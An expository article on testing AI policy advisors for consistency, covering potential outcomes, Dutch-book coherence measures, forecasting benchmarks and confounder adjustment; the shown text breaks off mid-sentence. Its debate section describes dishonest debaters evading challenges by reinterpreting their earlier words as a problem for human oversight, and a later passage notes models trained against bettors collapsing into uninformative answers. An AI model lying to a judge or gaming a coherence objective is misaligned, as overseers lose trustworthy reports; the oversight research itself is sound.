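# Consistency checks on causal, counterfactual and policy-consequence claims by AI advisors

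## Policy claims that no later event can settle

A consistency check tests several answers together without requiring the tester to know the correct ones. The tester asks questions whose true answers must fit a known relation, and looks for answers that break it. Researchers have used such checks on AI systems whose answers people cannot readily verify, such as chess engines and forecasting models. Advice about public policy is even harder to verify, because much of it concerns actions that nobody ends up taking.

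Suppose a city council is deciding whether to introduce a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. The council hopes the charge will help the city meet its air-quality target, an annual average of at most 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. It consults an advisor, an AI system that people ask what a policy will do, would do or would have done. The advisor's answers may be of five kinds, which differ in their resolution, the later event or record that settles whether a claim was true.

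| Kind of claim | Example | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forecast | The city will meet the target next year. | Next year's monitoring record, whatever the council does |
| Conditional forecast | If the council adopts the charge, the city will meet the target next year. | The same record, but only if the council adopts the charge |
| Effect of imposing the charge | Imposing the charge would lower fine particles by 1 microgram. | None: the effect is a difference between two outcomes, and the city shows one |
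| Past counterfactual | Had the council adopted the charge in 2021, the city would have met the target in 2022. | None: the city had no charge in 2022 |
| Cause of an observed change | The charge caused last year's fall in pollution. | None: the record shows the fall, but not what the air would have been like without the charge |

People easily confuse a conditional forecast with a claim about an effect. If the council adopts the charge and the city meets the target, the conditional forecast was true, even if wet and windy weather cleaned the air that year and the charge had no effect.

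Advisors often attach probabilities to their claims. Checking those probabilities takes a long record of outcomes, since one outcome cannot show that 70% was the right number. Of all the claims an advisor rated at 70%, about seven in ten should come true. Claims about effects, rejected policies and causes never enter such a record because no later event settles them, so an advisor could be badly wrong about them for years and still score well.

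### One outcome per city

Statisticians have long known of this obstacle, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In Holland's notation, a unit u (a pupil, a patient, a city) has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) under a treatment t, and Y_c(u) under a control c. The causal effect on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Suppose the city's air next year would hold 9.4 micrograms of fine particles with the charge and 10.3 without it. The effect is then −0.9, enough to decide whether the city meets its target. The council will measure 9.4 if it adopts the charge or 10.3 if it declines, but it can't measure both, so it can't observe the effect.

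The definition also means that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The charge has one effect compared with doing nothing and another compared with cheaper buses, so "the charge will cut pollution" is incomplete without a stated alternative.

Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that a unit stays the same over time, or that two units are alike. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that it would otherwise have stayed dark, and is usually right. That assumption is less safe for a city's air, which is far less steady. The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units, some given the treatment and others the control, instead of the effect on one. But the council governs one city, and Holland pointed out that if effects vary a good deal from place to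 place, the average may be irrelevant to a single unit, however carefully someone has estimated it.

New York, for example, began charging most vehicles that enter lower and midtown Manhattan in January 2025, and studies disagree about how much the toll has improved the air. The New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) compared a year of measurements with an estimate of what the air would have been without the toll. Its analysts could not simply compare 2025 with 2024, because weather, wildfire smoke, petrol prices, regulations and the electrification of buildings and vehicles also change the air from year to year. They based their estimate partly on a control site beside an expressway where they expected no change in traffic, and they found no significant difference inside the zone. Two months later, Columbia Climate School's *Study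 Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) described a study that compared monitors inside and outside the zone. It found that fine particles inside were about 13%, or 1.3 to 1.4 micrograms, below the expected level. According to Smart Cities Dive, an earlier study by Fraser, Park and colleagues (2025) found a reduction in the zone that grew from 0.8 micrograms in the first week to 4.9 in the twentieth.

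These findings conflict less than they seem to. A result of "no significant difference" is consistent with a modest fall, and the teams used different instruments, periods and baselines. No further reading of Manhattan's air can settle which team is closest, because they disagree about what the air would have been like in 2025 without a toll. Better methods may narrow the range of estimates.

### Observing a charge and imposing one

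A conditional probability, written P(y | x), is the probability of outcome y given the information that x occurs. An interventional probability, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if someone imposes x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined x. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 100 cities are split evenly between good and poor public transport, and that a congestion charge has no effect on air quality. Of the cities with good transport, 80% meet the air-quality target, compared with 20% of those with poor transport. Charges are easier to introduce where drivers can take a train instead, so 40 of the 50 cities with good transport have a charge, compared with 10 of the 50 with poor transport. Among the 50 cities with a charge, 32 + 2 = 34 meet the target, so P(target | charge) = 0.68. Among the 50 without one, 8 + 8 = 16 meet it, so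 P(target | no charge) = 0.32. If all 100 cities had to introduce the charge, 40 + 10 = 50 would still meet the target, so P(target | do(charge)) = 0.50.

Public transport is a confounder in this example, a factor that influences both whether a city adopts the policy and the outcome. Holland called the raw gap between the two groups, 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, the prima facie causal effect. When the treatment has the same effect on every unit, the raw gap equals the true effect plus the gap the two groups would have shown with no treatment. Here the true effect is 0, so the two groups would have differed by the full 0.36 without the policy. Random assignment removes this difference on average, because whether a city gets the policy no longer depends on its public transport.

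An advisor that answers 0.68 is therefore right if the question is about a city that turns out to have a charge, but wrong if it is about imposing a charge on a city. The question has to make clear which one the council means.

### Contradictions without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gave the general form of the test. The tester chooses questions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P, which a person can verify. If P holds, a second relation Q must hold among the true answers y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The tester puts the questions to the model and checks whether Q holds among its answers.

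Their simplest example is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win without doing so. By the same rule, if the council's advisor gives a 0.55 chance that the city adopts the charge and meets the target, but only a 0.45 chance that the city meets the target, the council can tell before the year begins that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

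Chess allowed a harder test because the best engines play far better than any human who might grade them. Fluri and colleagues had the engine Leela Chess Zero evaluate 400,000 positions from master-level games on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). They then swapped White's and Black's set-ups and had it evaluate the positions again. The swap should not change the evaluation, but the two values differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in about 0.01%. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation either when there are no pawns and no castling, but here differences were more common. Of 200,000 such positions, 20.2% gave a difference above 0.05 and 0.6% a difference above 0.25. In the worst examples they illustrate, a rotation or reflection changed the estimated chance of winning by as much as 69 percentage points.

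Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures in a related check by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. An evolutionary algorithm designed to find inconsistent positions found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling did.

If two positions have the same true value and the engine gives them 0.7 and 0.1, this kind of violation proves that at least one number is wrong. Finding out which requires further evidence. In one position Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it gave Black no chance at all. Examining the position showed that the first evaluation was wrong, because the move was a blunder that allowed White a mating attack. The severity of a contradiction between probabilities can also be measured. One measure is the amount a bettor could be sure of winning from someone who accepted bets at the stated odds.

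Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. An engine that scored every position as a draw would pass the mirroring and rotation checks, and an advisor that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would always give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. An advisor could also pass by consistently applying a false theory, for example that congestion charges raise pollution.

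Real models make consistent errors of this kind. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two families of frontier models on four sets of financial questions and found that 60% of all the wrong answers had a consistency score of 0.8 or higher. This share of errors alone does not give the probability that a consistent answer is wrong, which also depends on how many consistent answers were right.

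Consistency checks assume that the truth exists even when it is unknown, as Fluri and colleagues note in a parenthesis. This holds in chess, where every position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Forecasts need a further assumption, which *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) states in its appendix, that each event has a true probability under some model of the world. Holland's notation contains a similar assumption. A city that adopted the charge has a definite Y_c(u), a number for the air quality it would have had otherwise, and the only problem is that this number can't be observed. Philosophers dispute whether a claim about what would have happened always has a truth value. If some such claims have none, two answers can contradict each other without either being false.

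Policy advice can change the outcome it predicts. An advisor's forecast that the city will miss its target may persuade the council to adopt the charge, which changes the city's chance of meeting the target. Fluri and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their framework. Their checks put related questions to a model in parallel and do not account for the effect of an answer on the outcome.

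### What a judge can see

Contradictions matter for the oversight of AI because a person can often recognise one without being able to verify either half. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of oversight that depends on this. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In one example, the debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. The honest debater says it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. The other debater, who claims it shows a dog, has to call the green patch a blade of grass and then explain why there is no green just above or below it. Plausible lies become harder to find as the debate continues, because each one has to fit the surrounding facts.

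Holding the liar to one story seems to be much of the benefit. Irving and colleagues ran a small version with images of handwritten digits, in which the debaters revealed six pixels to a judge, itself a simple image classifier. On six random pixels the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Debate raised that to 74.4%, and to 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and stick to it. (Part of the last step comes from the scoring, since without the commitment any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar.)

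*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, describes dishonest human debaters who evaded challenges by reinterpreting their own earlier words. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other. The dishonest side must then either fix every detail beforehand, which gives the honest side a settled claim to argue against, or risk giving conflicting answers, which the honest side can quote to the judge.

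Debate has limits as a way to check these claims. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes arguments with many steps, one of which is false. If neither debater knows which one, the honest debater can't point out the error. Debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result stated in its title, which is a poor sign for plans to use cheap models as judges.

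Irving and colleagues also warned that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if no one ever reveals the coin. Similarly, no one can observe what the air quality would have been under a charge that the council rejected. A debater can still challenge the advisor's related answers. Suppose an advisor tells the council that the charge would remove 11% of vehicles, that traffic produces 14% of the fine particles in the centre, and that the charge, acting only through traffic, would cut those particles by 13%. Removing every vehicle would cut them by only 14%, and removing 11% of average vehicles would cut them by about 1.5%. The judge can see, without knowing what the rejected charge would have done, that either one of the three figures must be wrong or the charge would have to remove unusually dirty vehicles.

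The figures are close to New York's. Columbia Climate School gives the 11% and the 13%, and the New York City Health Department gives 14% as traffic's share of fine-particle emissions. New York's figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the 14% covers emissions across the whole city, and traffic may account for a much larger share of the pollution beside a Manhattan avenue. A debater defending the 13% would point this out, and the argument would turn to how much of the zone's pollution comes from traffic, which people can measure.

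## Betting tests of coherence for ordinary forecasts

A judge who catches an advisor in one contradiction does not know how many others there are or how serious they are. For ordinary forecasts, which later events settle, a tester can find out by treating each stated probability as the price of a bet. If some combination of bets at those prices makes money whatever happens, the probabilities contradict each other. Such a combination is called a Dutch book, and its guaranteed profit measures how serious the contradiction is.

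### De Finetti's theorem and the largest sure profit

Suppose an advisor gives an event a probability of 0.4. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens then costs 0.4, so the buyer gains 0.6 or loses 0.4. The tester assumes the advisor would buy or sell the bet at that price, because someone who believes the probability is 0.4 should think the bet fair from either side.

In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out when such prices are safe from a guaranteed loss. His theorem, as *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it, is that the probabilities given to a finite collection of events avoid every Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Probabilities with this property are called coherent.

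One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If one distribution lies behind all the prices, every bet has an expected gain of zero under it, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an expected gain above zero, so none exists. The other direction makes the theorem useful to a tester, because it guarantees that some set of bets will exploit any contradiction in a long list of answers, even one that is hard to spot.

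Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a computer to find those bets. The tester first lists the outcomes that the events can distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not, and let pᵢ be the advisor's probability for event i. A stake of bᵢ on event i then gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j, where a negative stake is a bet against the event. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible:

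largest sure profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor could increase the profit indefinitely by doubling every bet. The quantity to maximise and the limits on it are all linear, so the problem is a linear program that standard software can solve. The maximum is zero for coherent probabilities and positive for incoherent ones.

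In one set of answers from their experiments, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 (in units of its usual daily variation), 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges don't overlap and together make up the wide one, so the third probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A bettor who puts a third of a one-unit stake on each narrow range and a third against the wide one gains 0.0111 whatever the return. If the return falls in the lower range, the gain is (0.6000 − 0.3833 − 0.1833)/3, and the upper range gives the same total. If it falls outside both, the gain is (−0.4000 − 0.3833 + 0.8167)/3. An advisor to a city council would be incoherent in the same way if it gave these three probabilities for a fine-particle level of at most 9 micrograms, of 9 to 10,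 and of at most 10.

The sure profit is also the smallest amount by which a tester must be allowed to adjust each answer to make the whole set coherent. Here, the tester raises the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowers the third by the same amount. This gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, so the first two add up to the third, apart from rounding. A sure profit of 0.01 therefore means that any coherent set of answers differs from the advisor's by at least one percentage point on at least one answer.

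A tester who checks one rule at a time may omit the rule that the answers break. Andrews points out that the linear program avoids this problem. If the largest sure profit is zero, some probability distribution yields all the answers, so no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

Checking forecasts in small groups can miss an inconsistency across the whole set. In an invented example, a council is considering a congestion charge, cheaper buses and a ban on older diesel cars. The advisor gives each measure a 0.5 chance of adoption and each pair a 0 chance of both being adopted. The forecasts for any two measures and their pair are consistent, since the council could be equally likely to adopt either one and certain to adopt exactly one. The forecasts for all three are inconsistent, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive measures can't add up to more than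 1, and these add up to 1.5. A bettor can sell a one-unit bet on each measure for 0.5 and buy a one-unit bet on each pair for nothing. The profit is 0.5 if the council adopts one or two measures, and 1.5 if it adopts none or all three.

The guarantee covers only the answers the advisor has given, and a new question can always reveal a new contradiction. Checking can also take a lot of computation, since twenty yes-or-no events with no known relation between them have more than a million possible joint outcomes. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that checking every group of answers up to some fixed size is manageable, but checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Testers with many questions therefore often check only small groups of answers.

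### When the condition fails

Policy advice is often conditional, and a bet on a conditional forecast needs terms for what happens if the condition is not met. The usual solution is a called-off bet, which the bookmaker refunds in that case. A tester can use such bets to derive the rule that connects a conditional forecast with two unconditional ones.

Suppose the advisor gives a 0.5 chance that the council adopts the charge, a 0.6 chance that the city meets its air-quality target if the council adopts it, and a 0.2 chance that both happen. The first two numbers imply 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for both, so 0.2 is too low. A bettor can exploit this by buying the underpriced bet on both with a stake of 1, selling the bet on adoption with a stake of 0.6, and selling the conditional bet on the target with a stake of 1.

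| What happens | Buy "adopts and meets" at 0.2 | Sell "meets, if it adopts" at 0.6 | Sell "adopts" at 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council adopts, city meets target | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Council adopts, city misses target | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Council does not adopt | −0.2 | 0 (refunded) | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The profit equals the difference between 0.3 and 0.2. It is zero only if P(adopts) × P(meets, given adoption) = P(adopts and meets), which is the product rule for conditional probabilities.

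Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the violation differently. Instead of limiting the bettor's stakes, they imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gains ln p′ − ln p if it happens and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A conditional question whose condition fails resolves to "None" and pays nothing either way. Their arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee by moving the prices. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the condition, of the outcome given the condition, and of both, it comes to

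V = −2 ln( √(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)) )

For the advisor above, ab = 0.3 and c = 0.2, so V = −2 ln(√0.06 + √0.56) = −2 ln(0.99328) ≈ 0.0135. The trader earns this by moving the three prices to about 0.462, 0.534 and 0.247, where the third is the product of the first two. If the council doesn't adopt the charge, for instance, the trader gains 0.0735 on the question about adoption, loses 0.0600 on the question about both, and gets nothing from the conditional question.

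Real forecasters are never perfectly consistent, so Paleka and colleagues count a violation only when V is at least 0.01. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 has a V of about 0.01. The advisor's V is 0.0135, so it counts as a violation.

The two measures can rate the same error differently. If an advisor gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its opposite 0.01, the sum misses 1 by 0.1, as it does for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The linear program assigns both pairs a sure profit of 0.05, but the arbitrage metric gives about 0.057 for the first and 0.010 for the second. This difference matters for rare disasters, where moving from 1% to 10% is a large change in an advisor's advice.

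### Ten checks on the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Those models are now more than two years old, so the violation rates are out of date, but this was the first large-scale study of which checks correlate with forecasting accuracy. The team took some questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o combined them into related questions, another model call checked the logic, and each forecaster then answered every question separately.

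They compared the violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better on both measures, so a positive correlation means that forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
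|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same event in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
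| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The two conditional checks did well on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The negation check, the simplest of the ten, went with accuracy on one set and against it on the other. The expected-evidence check was no better as a guide, although it also involves conditional probabilities. (It is a form of the law of total probability, which Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested on much newer models.)

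Each correlation rests on only a dozen or so forecasters, several of which share a model and differ only in the prompt. Better models may also be more coherent and more accurate without one causing the other. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with errors on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge unrelated to forecasting, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The correlations for the arbitrage metric summed over all ten checks were only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49.

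The best reasoning models of the time still often gave inconsistent forecasts. OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded the 0.01 threshold on more than half of the negation checks in both sets of questions, and on 41% of the conditional checks in one set and 66% in the other.

These checks don't require known outcomes, so the team also published 3,000 of them on questions that will resolve by 2028. Later researchers have used them to test whether training a model to forecast well makes it more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose on the negation check.

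### Fifteen models and the full linear program

Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and replaced the list of separate checks with the linear program. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the stock, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of four ranges or in some combination of them. They asked about 14 such events for each of 100 stock-date pairs. They asked each question in a fresh session with no access to the other answers. The study covers 365,100 answers across all variations.

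Average sure profits ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Read as distances, these figures put GPT-OSS-120B's answers about 0.2 percentage points from the nearest coherent set and Mistral Small 3.2's about 20 points away. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but ranking the 15 models by Brier score gave largely the same order as ranking them by sure profit (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some models' training data may have included the actual returns, which could have improved their Brier scores.

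Coherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs, 101 differed significantly in sure profit and only 32 in Brier score. Good forecasters often have similar accuracy scores. FutureSearch, which runs a leaderboard of forecasting agents, could distinguish only 22 of 36 pairs by accuracy on 1,430 questions.

Andrews and Sarkar tested what makes answers less coherent by varying the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. They added a short personal note to each question, for example that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of these notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and some raised the sure profit about tenfold. The worst effects came from notes about feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling of "around 70%".

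If the note had only made the answers more optimistic, raising the probability of a gain and lowering the probability of a loss by the same amount, they would still have been coherent. But an anchor of 70% can pull both the probability of an event and the probability of its opposite towards 70%, which moves their total towards 140%.

Relevant information also sometimes reduced coherence. A company headline and step-by-step forecasting instructions each made it much worse, while a count of how often past returns landed in each range improved it. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation was not the main problem, and averaging repeated answers helped only a little.

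Asking about all 14 events at once brought the sure profit almost to zero. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the same pattern for questions about politics, economics and technology. When three models answered related questions in separate chats, most models' answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model.

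Dragonevskiy gives one reason why a model can give different probabilities for the same claim when asked separately. Suppose a model learns from two equally large groups of authors, one that asserts a claim and one that denies it, and that 70% of the first group write formally while 70% of the second write casually. A model that has learned this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. More text of the same kind would not remove the difference, because each answer is already correct as a prediction of what such an author would write. But the council asks only whether the claim is true, and a bettor who buys at 0.3 and sells at 0.7 earns 0.4 whether or not it is.

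A tester should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, for much the same reason that debaters in the OpenAI experiments questioned copies of their opponent that could not communicate. In a single chat, a model can see its earlier answers and make its numbers fit them, so coherence there doesn't show that a council's transport and health offices would get consistent answers if each consulted the advisor separately.

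### Repairing contradictory answers

The trader who profits from a contradiction also produces a corrected set of prices, so Paleka and colleagues tried using those prices as forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates questions related to the original one, gets an ordinary forecaster's answers to all of them, and returns the trader's corrected price for the original question. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the second answer implies 0.4 for the event, and ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.45.

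A single correction does not make the answers coherent, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. After the correction, the first two answers are about 0.55 and 0.65, as far apart as before. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure up to four times, with GPT-4o mini as the forecaster. The results after four rounds on the news questions were as follows:

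| Rule repaired | Average violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation of the conditional rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 to 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 to 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 to 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency with the rule it targeted. The negation repair produced the largest improvement, but it also doubled violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less accurate. The expected-evidence repair improved results on most of the other checks and the Brier score a little, perhaps because it makes the forecaster consider a second relevant event. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repairing forecasts to satisfy one check does not reliably improve results on the other checks or accuracy.

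*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever happens, under the Brier score or any similar rule that rewards honest probabilities. This guarantee applies to the set's total score, not to each forecast. For example, replacing answers of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite with 0.45 and 0.55 lowers the sum of squared errors from 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 to 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the answer about the event itself gets worse, and the total improves only because the answer about the opposite gets better. ArbitrageForecaster keeps one corrected answer from each set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guaranteed improvement in this example is also tiny, at 0.005.

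Training a model against a bettor may work better than correcting it afterwards, but it can teach the model to avoid contradiction by giving uninformative answers. Dragonevskiy trained small models to resist Dutch books and cut the profit a bettor could make from inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation about a hundredfold. In half of the runs, however, the model settled into answers that carried no useful information. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task. Even so, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent but also almost certain of most of its answers.

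### Which bets can be settled

The profits measure contradictions; nobody actually bets against these models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that a "sure loss" means a loss if people place the bets and settle them. The measure makes sense only if it is possible to settle the bets.

A tester who is wrong about which combinations of events can occur will find Dutch books that don't exist. Arithmetic determines the possible combinations for ranges of stock returns, but for questions in ordinary language they depend on exactly how the events are defined. For example, "the city meets its target" and "fine particles average at most 10 micrograms" are the same event if the target refers to the same monitors and the same year. Otherwise, it may be reasonable to give them different probabilities.

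The events also have to resolve eventually, though the tester need not wait for them to do so. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on a single day two, five and ten years ahead and found average sure profits of 0.007 to 0.008, several times the average for next-day returns. Even the ten-year answers can eventually be compared with an actual return if the company is still listed. A called-off bet also has a definite settlement. If the council rejects the charge, the bettor gets the stake back, so the price of the bet concerns only futures in which the council adopts the charge.

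A claim about the effect of imposing the charge is harder to test this way. No bettor can make a sure profit from the gap between 0.68 and 0.50 in the earlier example of 100 cities, because the first number is about observing a charge and the second is about imposing one. A tester could call the gap a contradiction only by knowing how cities come to have charges, which the laws of probability don't specify.

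## Conditional and interventional answers: when they must agree

In the example of 100 cities, the gap between 0.68 and 0.50 comes from a confounder, public transport. An advisor can have a similar reason to give two different probabilities for a single city. Suppose the city's council is waiting to hear about a national transport grant. The grant would pay for electric buses, which clean the air with or without a charge, and it would also make drivers more willing to accept a charge. If the council adopts the charge, that is evidence that it received the grant. If the government picked cities by lottery and imposed the charge on them, being picked would not be evidence about the grant. The city is therefore more likely to meet its target if the council adopts the charge itself than if the government imposes the same charge by lottery.

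The conditional probability can also be lower than the interventional one. Cities with the dirtiest air have the most reason to adopt a charge, so adoption may be a sign that a city is far from the target.

### When the two answers must match

For a policy that a city either has or lacks, P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal exactly when the cities that adopt the policy and the cities that don't would be equally likely to show the outcome under it. Random assignment guarantees this, as does any other way of choosing that is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) likewise prove that if an AI agent sets a variable by its own choice, independently of whatever normally determines that variable, the results it sees follow the interventional probability.

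Causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, give a more general test. The test is to erase the arrows that leave the policy and check whether any remaining path carries information between the policy and the outcome. If none does, observing the policy and imposing it give the same probability of the outcome. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) restates this test as one of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's rules. In the council's diagram, a path through the grant remains, so the answers may differ.

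Conditional and interventional answers can differ by almost any amount. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof for the extreme case, in which a hidden cause with probability p switches on both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Seeing X on makes it certain that Y is on, but switching X on by hand leaves the probability of Y at p, however small p is.

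A difference between an advisor's conditional and interventional answers is an error only if the advisor's own account of the confounders can't explain it. Giving the same number for both is also an error if that account requires them to differ. To find either error, a tester has to work out how large the difference should be under that account.

### Adjusting for a confounder

If z stands for the possible states of a confounder, such as "grant" and "no grant", the back-door formula gives the interventional probability:

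P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) × P(y | x, z)

The ordinary conditional probability averages the same success rates with different weights:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The second formula weights each state by how common it is among the cases that have the policy, and the first by how common it is among all cases. (The name comes from causal diagrams, where a confounder creates a path that enters the policy from behind, through an arrow that points into it.)

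One of Potash's test items shows the difference in a table of 500 batteries. Technicians chose a slow or fast charging protocol for each battery. According to the item, only the production line influenced both their choice and how well the batteries lasted.

| Production line | Charging | Kept over 80% of capacity | Did not | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Slow | 22 | 86 | 0.204 |
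| Older | Fast | 20 | 93 | 0.177 |
| Newer | Slow | 182 | 51 | 0.781 |
| Newer | Fast | 31 | 15 | 0.674 |

Of the 341 batteries on slow charging, 22 + 182 = 204 kept their capacity, so P(kept | slow) = 204/341 = 0.598. But 68% of those batteries came from the newer line, which supplied only 56% of all the batteries. If the technicians had to charge every battery slowly, the formula gives

P(kept | do(slow)) = 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

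The same calculation for fast charging gives 0.454, compared with an observed 0.321. Slow charging therefore raises a battery's chance of keeping its capacity by about 7 percentage points, whereas the raw difference is 28.

For the council, the grant plays the part of the production line. Suppose the advisor gives the grant a 0.5 chance, and thinks the council will adopt the charge with probability 0.8 if the grant arrives and 0.2 if it doesn't. With the charge in place, it gives the city a 0.7 chance of meeting the target if it has the grant and 0.2 if it has not. The overall chance of adoption is then 0.5, and adoption raises the probability of the grant from 0.5 to 0.8. The advisor's two answers should be

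P(target | charge) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

P(target | do(charge)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

An advisor that holds these beliefs and answers 0.60 to both questions contradicts itself, even though repeating a number may look like consistency.

The formula works only if z covers all the confounding and the policy does not change z. Traffic volume, for example, affects air quality, but the charge is supposed to reduce traffic. A tester who adjusted for traffic as if it were a confounder would remove the effect the council wants to know about.

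### Bounds that need no causal diagram

A tester who knows nothing about the confounders can still derive a relation between the two answers. Imagine that every case gets the policy x, and divide the cases into those that would have had it anyway and those that would not. Nothing changes for the first group, so its probability of the outcome is P(y | x). Let q be the probability that cases without x would have shown y under x. Then

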